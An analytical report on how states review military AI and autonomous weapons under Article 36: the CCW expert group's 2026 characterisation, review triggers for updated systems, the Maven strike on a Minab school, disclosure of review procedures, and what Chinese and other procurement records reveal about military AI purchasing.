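States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mainly in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting actually finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

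Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and attack a target with fatal results, without any action by its human operator.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called this a "working characterization". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, he explained that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. If a weapon can fire without an operator's approval, it seems a ministry could not exclude it from the text by promising that an operator would approve every shot.

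He also distinguished a class of targets from a group that people have picked out. A munition that chooses among armoured vehicles in an area falls within the characterisation, but one sent against a particular formation that officers have identified appears to fall outside it.

The GGE's text generally does not cover target-recommendation software, because a person has to act before anything happens to the target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that points out notable objects to its operator but cannot respond to them. The GGE's text therefore does little to settle whether states must review Lavender or similar systems.

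The phrase "operating together" may have more effect on sensor networks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, October 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari compares it with earlier drafts, which required "functionally integrated" components. He reads the old wording as covering only components that the weapon needed to work. For example, a missile battery can use data from a military weather station but can also fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system.

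The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant much the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is best placed may attack it. These components can change from one attack to the next. Because the text also depends on capability, a component could count as part of an autonomous weapon system just because it might contribute to an attack. Sari concludes that Article 36 could then require states to review equipment that is not in itself a weapon or a means of warfare, though he finds it unclear whether states intended this.

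His reading of the words is persuasive, but its legal consequence is less certain. The GGE was describing autonomous weapons for its own discussions and did not redefine "weapon" in the Protocol. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated before adoption that the text created no new obligations and that each state would conduct reviews under its existing ones. Reviewers could also take the more modest step of examining the network together with the weapon, much as the Netherlands and Switzerland would examine a missile with its sensor.

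A network with ten sensors, three analysis programs and five weapons offers 150 ways to connect one of each. Reviewers could not try them all, and would probably have to set conditions that every combination must meet, such as a minimum quality of sensor data before a weapon may fire. Without a review of these combinations, a minister could truthfully tell parliament that lawyers had approved all five weapons, although nobody had examined how the weapons behaved when connected to the rest of the network.

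In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the characterisation in the draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. At the CCW's review conference in November, states agreed to start developing rules over the next two years but did not decide whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

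### When an updated system counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and AI systems change after delivery. Buchan would review them again only after a material change. He would require another review if cyber defence software that guards a state's own networks were modified to enter attackers' networks in pursuit, but not if a drone were made lighter to save fuel. He also counts changes in the law as material, so binding rules on autonomous weapons could require states to review again systems that lawyers approved years earlier.

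The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 proposed a different trigger. It said states should review any development or modification that had "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The table compares this wording with other proposals in two cases, one where the supplier retrains the loitering munition's recogniser on new images and one where the army takes an unchanged munition from the desert to a city.

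| Proposal | Trigger for a new review | Retrained recogniser | Same munition, now in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchan | Material change to the weapon, means, method or law | If the change is material | Only if this is a new method |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Any change in use or capability | If capability changes | Yes |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | Modification with a significant impact on targeting functions or effects | If the impact is significant | Probably not, as nobody has modified it |
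| US alternative, as Brazil recalled it | Substantial change in the circumstances of lawful use | If it affects where or how the army may lawfully use it | Probably not, as the lawful uses are the same |
| Australia | Review continues throughout the system's life | Yes | Yes |

The British trigger best covers the move to the city, which could be the more dangerous of the two changes. The GGE wording would not cover it unless the original approval was limited to the desert and somebody enforced the limit. But if a product changes every week, "any change in capability" could mean weekly reviews, so some threshold seems unavoidable.

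A threshold based on impact requires someone to measure the impact before deciding whether a legal review is needed. Suppose retraining raises the munition's false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles from 1% to 3%. If engineers test the new version on 100 civilian vehicles, there is about a 20% chance that they will see no more than one false alarm and conclude that nothing has changed. With 300 vehicles, the chance of seeing three or fewer is about 2%. A harmful update could therefore pass a small test and leave no legal record. The original legal opinion could reduce this risk by setting a maximum error rate and a minimum test size, and by requiring another review of any update that fails the test.

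States were still arguing about the clause on modifications the day before they adopted the report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, the US delegate said his country could not accept the clause. Peru wanted to keep it, and Brazil, which called the paragraph "absolutely central", suggested going back to the alternative US wording. The British delegate thought reviewers need to know whether forces can still use the modified system lawfully, whereas the draft seemed to test whether the modification itself complied with IHL. She also pointed out that the clause mentioned only IHL, although the one before it covered international law as a whole.

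States also disputed whether there was a duty to conduct reviews at all. The December draft used "should", but by September the text had "must", qualified by a reference to each state's legal obligations. The United States proposed deleting "must", and Turkey objected to wording taken from a protocol it had not joined.

Reviews are even harder to schedule when a ministry buys AI as a service. Goussac and Liivoja observe that armed forces acquire some AI more like a service than like goods, because it needs repeated changes to stay safe and effective. A review tied to the purchase of a finished product then has no obvious date. If the supplier can update the model remotely, the ministry may not know there is anything to review unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice.

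The December draft dealt more directly with systems that change themselves. It called on states to ensure that a system could not significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during operations. Changes made by a supplier's engineers may be much larger, but the provision would not cover them because they involve human intervention.

Commanders could in principle fill some of the gap, since Article 36 does not require a standing committee and Buchan accepts that a commander may conduct a review with a legal adviser. He doubts this would work for complex AI, because people in the field are unlikely to have the technical knowledge or access to experts. Without either, a unit that received new software overnight would have to trust whoever sent it.

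### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Maven is an AI-enabled system from Palantir that the US military uses in targeting. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

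Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed, or whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Palantir, the supplier, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Outsiders cannot check that claim either.

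The pace of the strikes is suggestive but proves little about the school. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams may have worked at once, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier. An investigator would need to know how long people spent checking this target.

No legal review of Maven appears to be public, nor does any statement that US lawyers decided it did not need one. A review may still exist, since states often classify them, but US policy may not have required one. If Maven only recommends or organises targets, it would not have met the Army's 1979 definition of a weapon system, and the United States does not generally review means of warfare. Under Buchan's test, Maven would be a means of warfare because it processes information for targeting, so a party to the Protocol that bought it would have to review it.

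A review might not have prevented the strike. If the cause was an old record that still listed the building as military, the software could have worked as designed, and lawyers who checked only how well it recognised objects would have found nothing wrong. A review of the whole targeting process might have led them to ask how old the data could be, whether the screen showed its age, and who had to confirm it before an attack. They could then have made a recent check a condition of use, but that would have helped only if people followed it, and according to the officials' reported account, people ignored warnings.

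Maven also reportedly ran Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision. If Anthropic does not know, the answer probably has to come from the military's records of what analysts asked Claude and what they did with its replies.

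## What states have disclosed about their weapons reviews

International law does not require the Pentagon to publish any legal opinion US lawyers may have written on Maven. Parties to Additional Protocol I are almost as free to keep their reviews secret, since Article 36 does not require them to disclose their conclusions. What outsiders know about weapons reviews therefore depends mostly on national law and on what governments have volunteered.

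### What the law and the Red Cross ask states to share

The ICRC's official commentary on the Protocol reads Article 36 as implying a duty to set up an internal review procedure, and other parties can ask about that procedure. The ICRC's 2006 guide ties this to Article 84, which requires parties to send each other "the laws and regulations" they adopt to apply the Protocol. Of the six states that had made their procedures available by 2006, five had set them up through an instruction, directive or order of the defence ministry. A reluctant government could argue that such an internal order is not a regulation, and a state that has no procedure has nothing to send. Article 84 also applies only between governments, so it gives a member of parliament no right to see even the procedure.

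The guide leaves each state to decide who may read its review records and whether to release them in whole or in part. It suggests that states weigh the value of openness between government departments and towards outside experts and the public, and of sharing experience with other states. According to the guide, the decision will also depend on whether the weapon itself is confidential. This criterion works for a secret missile but is less helpful for a loitering munition that its maker advertises at arms fairs, because very few people know the error rates of even a publicly known weapon like this.

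The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the Red Cross movement and all parties to the Geneva Conventions, has made similarly limited requests. At its 27th meeting and again at its 28th, in 2003, it encouraged states to exchange information on their review mechanisms and procedures. The plan adopted in 2003 calls for "rigorous and multidisciplinary" reviews, but it describes the exchange as voluntary and contains no request for states to share their conclusions. The conference's requests are not binding, but they extend to states outside the Protocol, including the United States and Israel, which belong to the conference.

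According to a briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36 (2016), the ICRC encouraged states to share how they had ensured that existing weapons with autonomous functions comply with IHL. A useful answer would have to describe at least one real review. Article 36 noted that states' own calls for more transparency had so far focused on review procedures and the national capacity to carry them out.

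Even the requests about procedure have had modest results. The ICRC (2017) called progress on Article 36 reviews "slow" and expected an updated guide to help. The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) still described the update as a project, meant to reflect current state practice and identify the difficulties of reviewing new technologies.

### How many states have a procedure

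Of the two counts given earlier, Jevglevskaja's figure of at least twenty states, from 2021, is the more recent. Buchan published the figure of fewer than twenty in 2026 but took it from *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist. Twenty states would be about 11% of the Protocol's 174 parties, or about 10% if the twenty include Israel and the United States, which are not parties.

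Both figures count only known procedures. A state can have its weapons reviewed by a committee that meets as needed, or by a single official. If it tells no one, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a state that conducts no reviews. Undisclosed procedures partly explain the low count, but probably not most of it. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no procedure and would have to develop one from scratch.

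The most detailed public collection of these disclosures is the SIPRI compendium that Boulanin and Verbruggen published in 2017. It covers New Zealand, the United States and seven European states, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. SIPRI wanted to let these states show their commitment to the law, and to give others a model to copy. The compendium does not cover China, Russia, Israel or Turkey, or any state in Africa, Asia or Latin America. France is also missing, although it had taken part in a SIPRI seminar on reviews two years earlier.

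The entries are the governments' own descriptions, so they show how each procedure is supposed to work. Some also candidly describe what happened in practice. Switzerland did not review weapons systematically before 2007. New Zealand had kept an internal record of its reviews only within the previous decade. The Dutch commission had reviewed a method of warfare just once. Sweden's reviewers handled two or three weapons a year, a figure that outsiders can compare with the number of weapons introduced. If the Swedish forces introduced ten new types of weapon in a year and the reviewers reported three reviews, a member of parliament could ask whether the other seven had been reviewed.

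Descriptions of procedure have also exposed gaps without any state having to release a legal opinion. Outsiders learned from them that Dutch reviewers do not usually consider reliability, and that the US Defense Department has no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare. The British and German entries show that both states treat nuclear weapons as outside Article 36.

### Who sits on the reviewing bodies and who may read their files

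The table compares five national bodies. Four of the entries come from the compendium. Australia is not in the compendium, so its entry is based on the ICRC guide and describes the position in 2006.

| State | Who reviews | Part played by outsiders | Who may read the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The head of the defence force's legal service | Defence agencies for health, capability and science supply advice and experts | Freedom of information law applies to the reviews |
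| Netherlands | A working group, then a commission of the Chief of Defence and senior legal, policy, equipment and medical officials | The working group may invite external or non-governmental experts | Government employees who need to know |
| Sweden | Legal, technical, medical and military experts appointed by the government | The body is independent of the armed forces | Anyone may request the decisions and any unclassified documents |
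| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the three services | Scientists, doctors and the companies that build the equipment are consulted | No rule given |
| United States | Authorised lawyers, mainly in the service buying the weapon | Lawyers elsewhere in the Defense Department often give their agreement | Generally the office that produced the record |

Sweden's arrangement is the most open of the five and formally the most independent. The members of its review body report to the government once a year. Their independence is limited because the experts on arms technology come from the agency that buys Sweden's weapons and from the state's defence research institute. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because those experts probably understand the weapons best.

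Outside experts make a review harder to manipulate, because a procurement team could mislead one lawyer more easily than a panel that includes a doctor and an engineer. But they add little to what the public knows. The Belgian commission, for example, may consult an academic, who would see the file but presumably could not discuss it. For AI, the experts' field matters as much as their independence. None of the nine entries in the compendium lists a permanent seat for a software specialist, although most of the bodies can call one in.

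The rules on access to reviews vary more than the rules on membership. New Zealand told SIPRI that the public may be able to obtain information under its Official Information Act. Germany decides on access case by case. A legal right to request a review is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone outside the ministry has read it. The ICRC guide lists Belgium among the states whose access laws apply to reviews, but Belgium restricts its reviews to people who need to know, even though it does not classify them.

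Accounts of US practice conflict. The 2006 guide, relying on the Pentagon lawyer W. Hays Parks, reports that most US reviews are unclassified and that the public can obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. The compendium, relying on the US reply of 2017, reports that the records are classified because they contain proprietary data and classified information. Practice may have become stricter, or weapons may have become more sensitive. The US may also have used "classified" loosely in its reply, since a company's trade secrets alone do not justify national security classification. The 2017 account is the safer guide to what a requester should expect because it is later and comes from the government itself, but some older reviews may still be available.

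Foreign governments may see more of a weapons review than the public does. When the United States exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from the review. The Netherlands may accept another government's assessment as an assurance if that government will substantiate it or if the Dutch reviewers trust its record. They never accept a manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient. Buchan quotes a warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". A buyer can insist on seeing the evidence for those assertions, which citizens of the selling state usually can't do.

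When Norway's defence organisation sends a purchase to the ministry for approval, the papers must show that someone has assessed the purchase under international law, unless it obviously falls outside Article 36. Someone who obtained those papers could confirm that an assessment took place without seeing the legal opinion.

### Reviews that governments have published

Governments can publish a complete review. In October 1997 the US Army's legal journal, *The Army Lawyer*, printed Parks's opinion on a new combat shotgun for the American armed services. Parks explained why the services wanted the weapon, and described the use of shotguns in earlier wars and Germany's protest in 1918 that American shotguns caused unnecessary suffering. He then examined the gun and its ammunition under the rules on unnecessary suffering and expanding bullets, and concluded that the weapon was lawful.

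The published opinion discloses the result and much of the evidence behind it, so a reader can follow the argument and dispute it. An outsider can also check much of both, because the historical sources are open to anyone and a ballistics laboratory could test what buckshot does without the army's help.

An equally detailed opinion on the loitering munition would be much harder to check, even if its legal reasoning were just as clear. Its conclusion would depend on how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and only the ministry and the manufacturer would have the trial data. If the ministry removed the data before publication, readers would learn which rules the lawyers applied but little about whether the weapon satisfies them.

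The shotgun is also unrepresentative. It was a familiar kind of weapon with few technical secrets, and the army had something to gain from publicly answering critics who had been making the same objection for eighty years. Governments are likely to publish the reviews they are most confident about, so even if a few published reviews were all rigorous, that would not show that the unpublished ones are.

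Governments have been more willing to explain how they review military AI than to discuss particular systems. Australia issued a guide to its reviews in April 2024, including its plans for autonomous weapons. It had already begun hosting meetings where officials compare how they conduct reviews. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts spent the first day describing how their states review autonomous weapons and AI-enabled capabilities, and the organisers published a summary in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Officials can usefully describe their methods without naming a system or saying whether it passed review.

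According to the compendium's 2017 description, the US directive on autonomous weapons required a policy review for certain systems in addition to the ordinary legal one. Two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a system before formal development and again before fielding. Because the directive is public, anyone asking about one of these systems knows that there should be two approvals and a legal opinion, and which offices should hold them.

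It is fairly clear that states have disclosed more about their review procedures than about their findings. Ten states, the nine in the compendium and Australia, have let outsiders read at least an outline of how they review weapons. Findings seem to become public one at a time, either because somebody requested a document in a country with a strong access-to-information law or because a government saw an advantage in publishing. The numerical standards a weapon had to meet and its trial results are even less public than the findings.

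### Whether openness about procedure is enough

No international body verifies military AI the way inspectors verify nuclear and chemical commitments, so Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, regard national reviews as the main way for a state to show that it can use its AI lawfully. They argue that a state can do this by explaining how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. In their view, it need not disclose the outcome of a particular review or the technical detail behind it, since it has legitimate reasons to protect both.

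The case for disclosing review procedures is strongest for rival states, which would never receive each other's test data anyway. It is useful to know that a neighbour reviews its AI after every major update, and the neighbour reveals very little by saying so. The request that states disclose their standards could also be more demanding than it looks. Most governments could meet it by listing public treaties if it covers only the legal rules, but few of the published procedures come close if it includes the error rate that reviewers will tolerate.

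The argument is weaker for a legislature. A member of parliament voting on money for the loitering munition needs to know whether it passed review and on what conditions. Even a good description of the procedure would not give her this information or establish that the lawyers followed the procedure. Some of the doubt that Buchan attributes to secrecy would therefore remain, because a ministry could publish an excellent procedure and rarely use it.

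Article 36's briefing paper drew a different lesson from other kinds of regulation, describing work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that suggested benefits in making "certain results or processes public" and in clear political accountability for the outcome. Nobody in this debate seriously proposes publishing everything.

### The grounds for secrecy

If a journalist asks the ministry for its legal opinion on the loitering munition, the ministry can refuse on three reasonable grounds, which protect different parts of the document.

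National security is the reason for withholding that covers the most information. An opinion that describes a munition's sensors, its failure rates and the conditions that confuse it would help an adversary defeat it. The ICRC guide notes that access-to-information laws exempt sensitive information of this kind. The objection is much weaker for the name of the reviewing body or the date of the opinion, because neither would help an adversary counter the weapon.

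States can withhold weapons reviews to protect manufacturers' commercial secrets. The Dutch rules on access take account of proprietary information in the opinions, and the United States told SIPRI that proprietary data was one reason for keeping its records closed. This reason will probably matter more with AI, because suppliers hold so much of the evidence. It should not cover what the ministry's own lawyers wrote or the maximum error rate the state decided to accept, even if the company owns the training data.

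Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice between lawyers and their clients, fits the British system well because the ministry describes its reviews as written legal advice. If officials expected their lawyers' doubts to be published, they might stop asking for advice or ask for it orally. But a weapons review is also a decision that a treaty requires the state to make. A government can reasonably keep the advice confidential and still announce the decision, much as it publishes a new law without the legal memoranda that preceded it.

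British and American access laws let officials withhold information to protect defence, commercial interests or legal privilege, but none of these grounds is absolute. In the United Kingdom, officials who rely on any of them must still weigh the public interest in disclosure. The US act separately exempts classified information, trade secrets and privileged documents, but it requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A ministry that withholds a whole legal opinion because three pages contain sensor data is probably withholding more than these laws allow.

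A refusal can be informative, because if the ministry replies that the opinion is privileged, it confirms that an opinion exists. For Maven, even that would be new information, because it would show that US lawyers had treated the software as something they needed to review. However, both countries' laws let an agency refuse, in some circumstances, to confirm or deny that it holds a record.

Ministries also have reasons for secrecy that they are less likely to state when refusing a request. Dutch reviews consider general policy and "potential publicity concerns" as well as the law. Norwegian reviewers are supposed to examine whether allies have different legal obligations or interpret the same ones differently, so an opinion may contain blunt remarks about an ally. They also consider rules that Norway may soon accept, so publishing an opinion during a negotiation could reveal Norway's expectations.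 Protecting relations with allies is a legitimate aim, but avoiding bad publicity is a poor reason to withhold a finding about civilian safety.

### What a redacted review could contain

The ministry could release some parts of the munition's review with almost no drawback. A single line in a public register could give the date, the body that carried out the review, the stage of the purchase, the software version and the result, including whether the lawyers attached conditions. If the register showed approval of version 2 and the army was flying version 4, the member of parliament would know to ask whether version 4 had been reviewed. In 2006, Australia's rules required the head of the legal service to keep a formal record of every weapon reviewed, with a copy of each review. Those records could have supplied the information for such a register.

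A defence ministry could often publish the legal reasoning too, with modest cuts. It could remove the passages about allies and future negotiations without damaging the rest. Readers would see which treaties the lawyers considered, whether they applied the targeting rules to the software, and whether they treated the Martens Clause as a separate test. Other governments would probably benefit most, particularly those that have never reviewed an AI system and have no example to work from.

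Performance standards and conditions of use are harder to disclose. The ministry could publish its limit on false alarms for civilian vehicles, which is less sensitive than the detection rate. Some conditions are harmless to publish, such as a requirement that operators complete a particular course. A rule confining the munition to open country is more sensitive, so the ministry may have to disclose it only to a parliamentary committee in closed session. The full technical description and raw trial data would normally stay secret, although the ministry could list the trials, their dates and who ran them.

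The ministry decides what to black out, and a reader can't tell whether a missing paragraph conceals a sensor's range or a failed trial. An information commissioner or a judge with access to the full text might be able to.

Without identifying any weapon, governments could also publish how many reviews they completed, how many approvals carried conditions, and how many requests the armed services withdrew after a warning from the lawyers. Withdrawals matter because they may take the place of formal rejections in a system like the Dutch one. But in states that review few weapons, totals can reveal individual results. If Sweden announced that it had reviewed three weapons in a year and refused one, and two of the three then entered service, everybody would know which had failed. A total covering five years, or perhaps ten to fifteen reviews, would conceal this better but arrive too late for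 a legislator deciding on this year's purchase.

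## What tenders, budgets and contract awards reveal

A ministry that keeps its legal review of a loitering munition secret may still have to describe the munition to companies that want to build it. Legislators normally see a budget before they vote on it, and many governments announce who won a contract because secrecy makes corruption easier. Officials write these records to buy equipment, not to explain their use of AI, but outsiders can read some of them without asking the ministry.

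### What each record can show

The armed forces set out what they need in a requirement document. Officials turn part of it into a request for proposals (RFP), which invites companies to make offers. The money comes from a budget line. Officials name the winner in an award notice, and a spending database tracks the sums committed to the contract. The table shows what an outsider might learn from each record if it is public.

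| Record | Purpose | Supplier | Price | Timing | Required human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement document | Usually the fullest account | Not yet known | Sometimes an estimate | When forces need it | Yes, if the forces specify one |
| RFP | Often detailed | Not yet known | Sometimes a ceiling | Delivery deadline | Yes, if bidders must design for it |
| Budget line | Broad programme aims | Sometimes | Planned spending | Year by year | Rarely |
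| Award notice | Often only a title | Yes, sometimes with losing bidders | Often | Date of award | Only if the title mentions it |
| Spending database | A short description | Yes | Sums committed so far | Dates of award and changes | Almost never |

None of these records can show how well the system performs. If the RFP requires the munition to recognise 95% of armoured vehicles, that figure is a target, and only later tests can show whether the supplier met it. The records also can't show how troops use the munition.

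The requirement document and the request for proposals (RFP) are the best places to look for the human role in an attack, because that role affects the design. If an operator must approve each attack, the system needs a radio link to the munition and a screen for the operator. However, including an approval button in the design does not oblige the army to use it.

An RFP can also identify the software inside a system. In March 2025 a Chinese military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). An outsider who read the notice would know about this requirement before any supplier had won the work.

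Budget lines cover more money than award notices, including money for research that has not yet led to a contract. But ministries tend to organise budgets by programme, so analysts have to decide which programmes count as AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects estimates of US defence spending on AI in 2020 that range from $800 million to $1.3 billion. Unmanned and autonomous systems account for another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, so the total depends mostly on whether analysts count those systems as AI.

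Spending databases, such as the US government's USAspending.gov, are most useful for following a supplier over several years. If an army's contract with a munition maker grew from $2 million to $40 million, the army would probably have moved from trials to buying in quantity, though the contract description might still be no more than "engineering services".

### China's notices in 2020

In January 2015 China opened a military procurement website, partly to help private companies enter the defence market, as IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported. Companies that have never worked with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, need to see what it wants to buy, and foreign researchers can read the same notices.

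CSET collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret, though the proportion varied greatly by type of notice.

| Type of notice | Number | Marked confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 5,620 | 52% |
| Inquiry to suppliers | 12,931 | 5% |
| Invitation to bid | 10,691 | 30% |
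| Award after bidding | 17,239 | 13% |
| Award to a sole supplier | 3,847 | 8% |
| Change or cancellation | 2,845 | 25% |
| Other | 13,034 | 48% |

The requirements, which would have revealed the most about what the PLA wanted AI to do, were the most heavily restricted. The awards were mostly public but contained less detail. The percentages also leave out any purchases China never announced at all.

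CSET looked for AI contracts by searching the names of the 18,354 public equipment awards for any of 14 terms, such as "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning". The search produced 523 matches. The researchers removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9% of the public equipment awards. The search would have missed any AI contract whose name contained none of the 14 terms.

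Intelligent or autonomous vehicles were the largest group, with 121 contracts, most of them for aircraft. CSET found it difficult to tell from the notices which aircraft were truly autonomous and which had a remote pilot, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in autonomous weapons.

Prices appeared in 205 of the 343 notices. They averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data. These are small sums for a military of China's size, and CSET thinks the military's largest programmes are probably classified or otherwise missing.

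CSET estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about 1.9% of the roughly $86 billion that CSET attributes to equipment in China's official defence budget. The estimate assumes that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending, although a $1,300 alarm and a warship each count as one contract. The 205 AI contracts with known prices totalled only about $49 million. CSET regards its figure as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are likely to be secret and much of the money goes into research. That is plausible, but if AI contracts are usually cheaper than other equipment contracts, the true figure could be lower.

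### The successor study

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, repeated the exercise for CSET with notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and found 2,857 AI-related awards. After a first keyword search, they classified each notice twice, once by checking its title against longer lists of AI and non-AI terms and once by asking a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to apply their definition of AI. When the two results disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

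This method saves a lot of reading, but if both checks misjudge a notice in the same way, nobody would normally catch the error. The definition is also broad. It includes data collection and hardware that might carry AI, and the list of AI terms includes general words such as "software" and "server". The rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 is a poor measure of growth because the later study used a different definition and covered three times as many months.

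Comparisons within the later study are safer. It contains 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives 16%). Their total value rose by 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA bought significantly more AI, but the increase could also reflect the PLA publishing a larger share of its purchases.

The study is strongest on suppliers. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, and the researchers closely examined the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions, but their contracts were worth only $100.8 million, against $242.9 million for the state-owned companies. Contract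 counts alone would therefore suggest that new companies led the market, although the old defence conglomerates led by value.

The label "nontraditional" also depends on what companies disclose. iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, the most in this group, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. Chinese corporate records can hide such connections, so McFaul and colleagues expect many of the other companies to have informal ties to the state.

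Notices vary in how much detail they give. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 in November 2023 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A rival would learn the supplier, the price and the date from this notice, but almost nothing about the algorithm. The title of a notice for Tsinghua University was more informative. It described software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues suggest the PLA could use to test how drones select targets.

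Prices were available for 2,090 of the awards and totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is close to the 2020 average. If the other awards had the same average price, the total would be about $730 million over two years. That is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion a year in CSET's earlier estimate. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, but too few to explain the difference. Either most of the PLA's AI spending never appears in public awards or the earlier estimate was too high, and there is not enough information in the notices to determine which.

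### What a rival can learn, and for how long

The Chinese studies show that a rival can learn a lot from procurement records without the buyer's cooperation. CSET identified hundreds of suppliers without a treaty, an inspection or an answer from a Chinese official. American officials can use such a list to decide which companies to restrict. Of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 study, only 8% appeared on US export control and sanctions lists, and McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the newer companies and research institutions were still free of US sanctions.

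Procurement records can also correct assumptions about who is ahead. CSET compared US and Chinese military purchases from April to November 2020 and found that the two countries were giving similar attention to a similar set of AI applications. Chinese analysts could make the same comparison from American records.

However, the notices are a biased sample. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were surprisingly explicit. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to make deepfakes. But most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system.

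Probasco and colleagues think the PLA went into such detail to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the public notices overrepresent the jobs for which the PLA wanted new suppliers. A state-owned missile maker with the right clearances can receive its instructions privately. This bias probably inflates the share of new companies in the award data too. McFaul and colleagues accept that their sample does not represent all of the PLA's AI purchases.

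An RFP is also only a request, so the PLA may have received no good offers for its 80-aircraft control system, or bought a system that did not work. A rival would overestimate the PLA if it treated every request as a capability, and would miss the PLA's largest programmes if it looked only at public awards.

The RFPs have since disappeared from the internet. Probasco and colleagues quote from them but don't cite individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive, and invite readers to contact them with questions. CSET published the raw award data behind its 2021 study, so readers can check its count of 343 contracts. Probasco and colleagues do not explain why the RFPs went offline. A government that sees foreign analysts using its notices to choose sanctions targets has an obvious reason to withdraw them, though withdrawing them would make it harder to reach the new suppliers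 it wants.

### Which records survive when buying speeds up

All this assumes that a ministry writes down a requirement, invites bids and announces a winner. Several governments are shortening that process for AI. Goussac and Boulanin studied Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, which are each doing so differently.

Ukraine uses cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Because Russian jamming can cut a drone's radio link, some drones use AI to carry out part of an attack on their own. Military units can order such products directly through the online marketplace of Brave1, a state-led initiative that connects the armed forces with technology companies. A unit that chooses from a catalogue has little need to write a request for proposals, so there may be no document explaining what it wanted the AI to do or what role it expected a person to play, only a catalogue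 entry describing what the seller offers.

A marketplace could leave a good record of purchases, since each order links a product to a buyer and a date. Ukraine has strong reasons not to publish that information during a war, but a Ukrainian auditor might find it easier to use than paperwork from hundreds of separate tenders. The quality of the purchasing decisions is harder to judge. An essay from SIPRI warns that when individual units make their own purchases, officials who understand AI may never examine the suppliers' claims.

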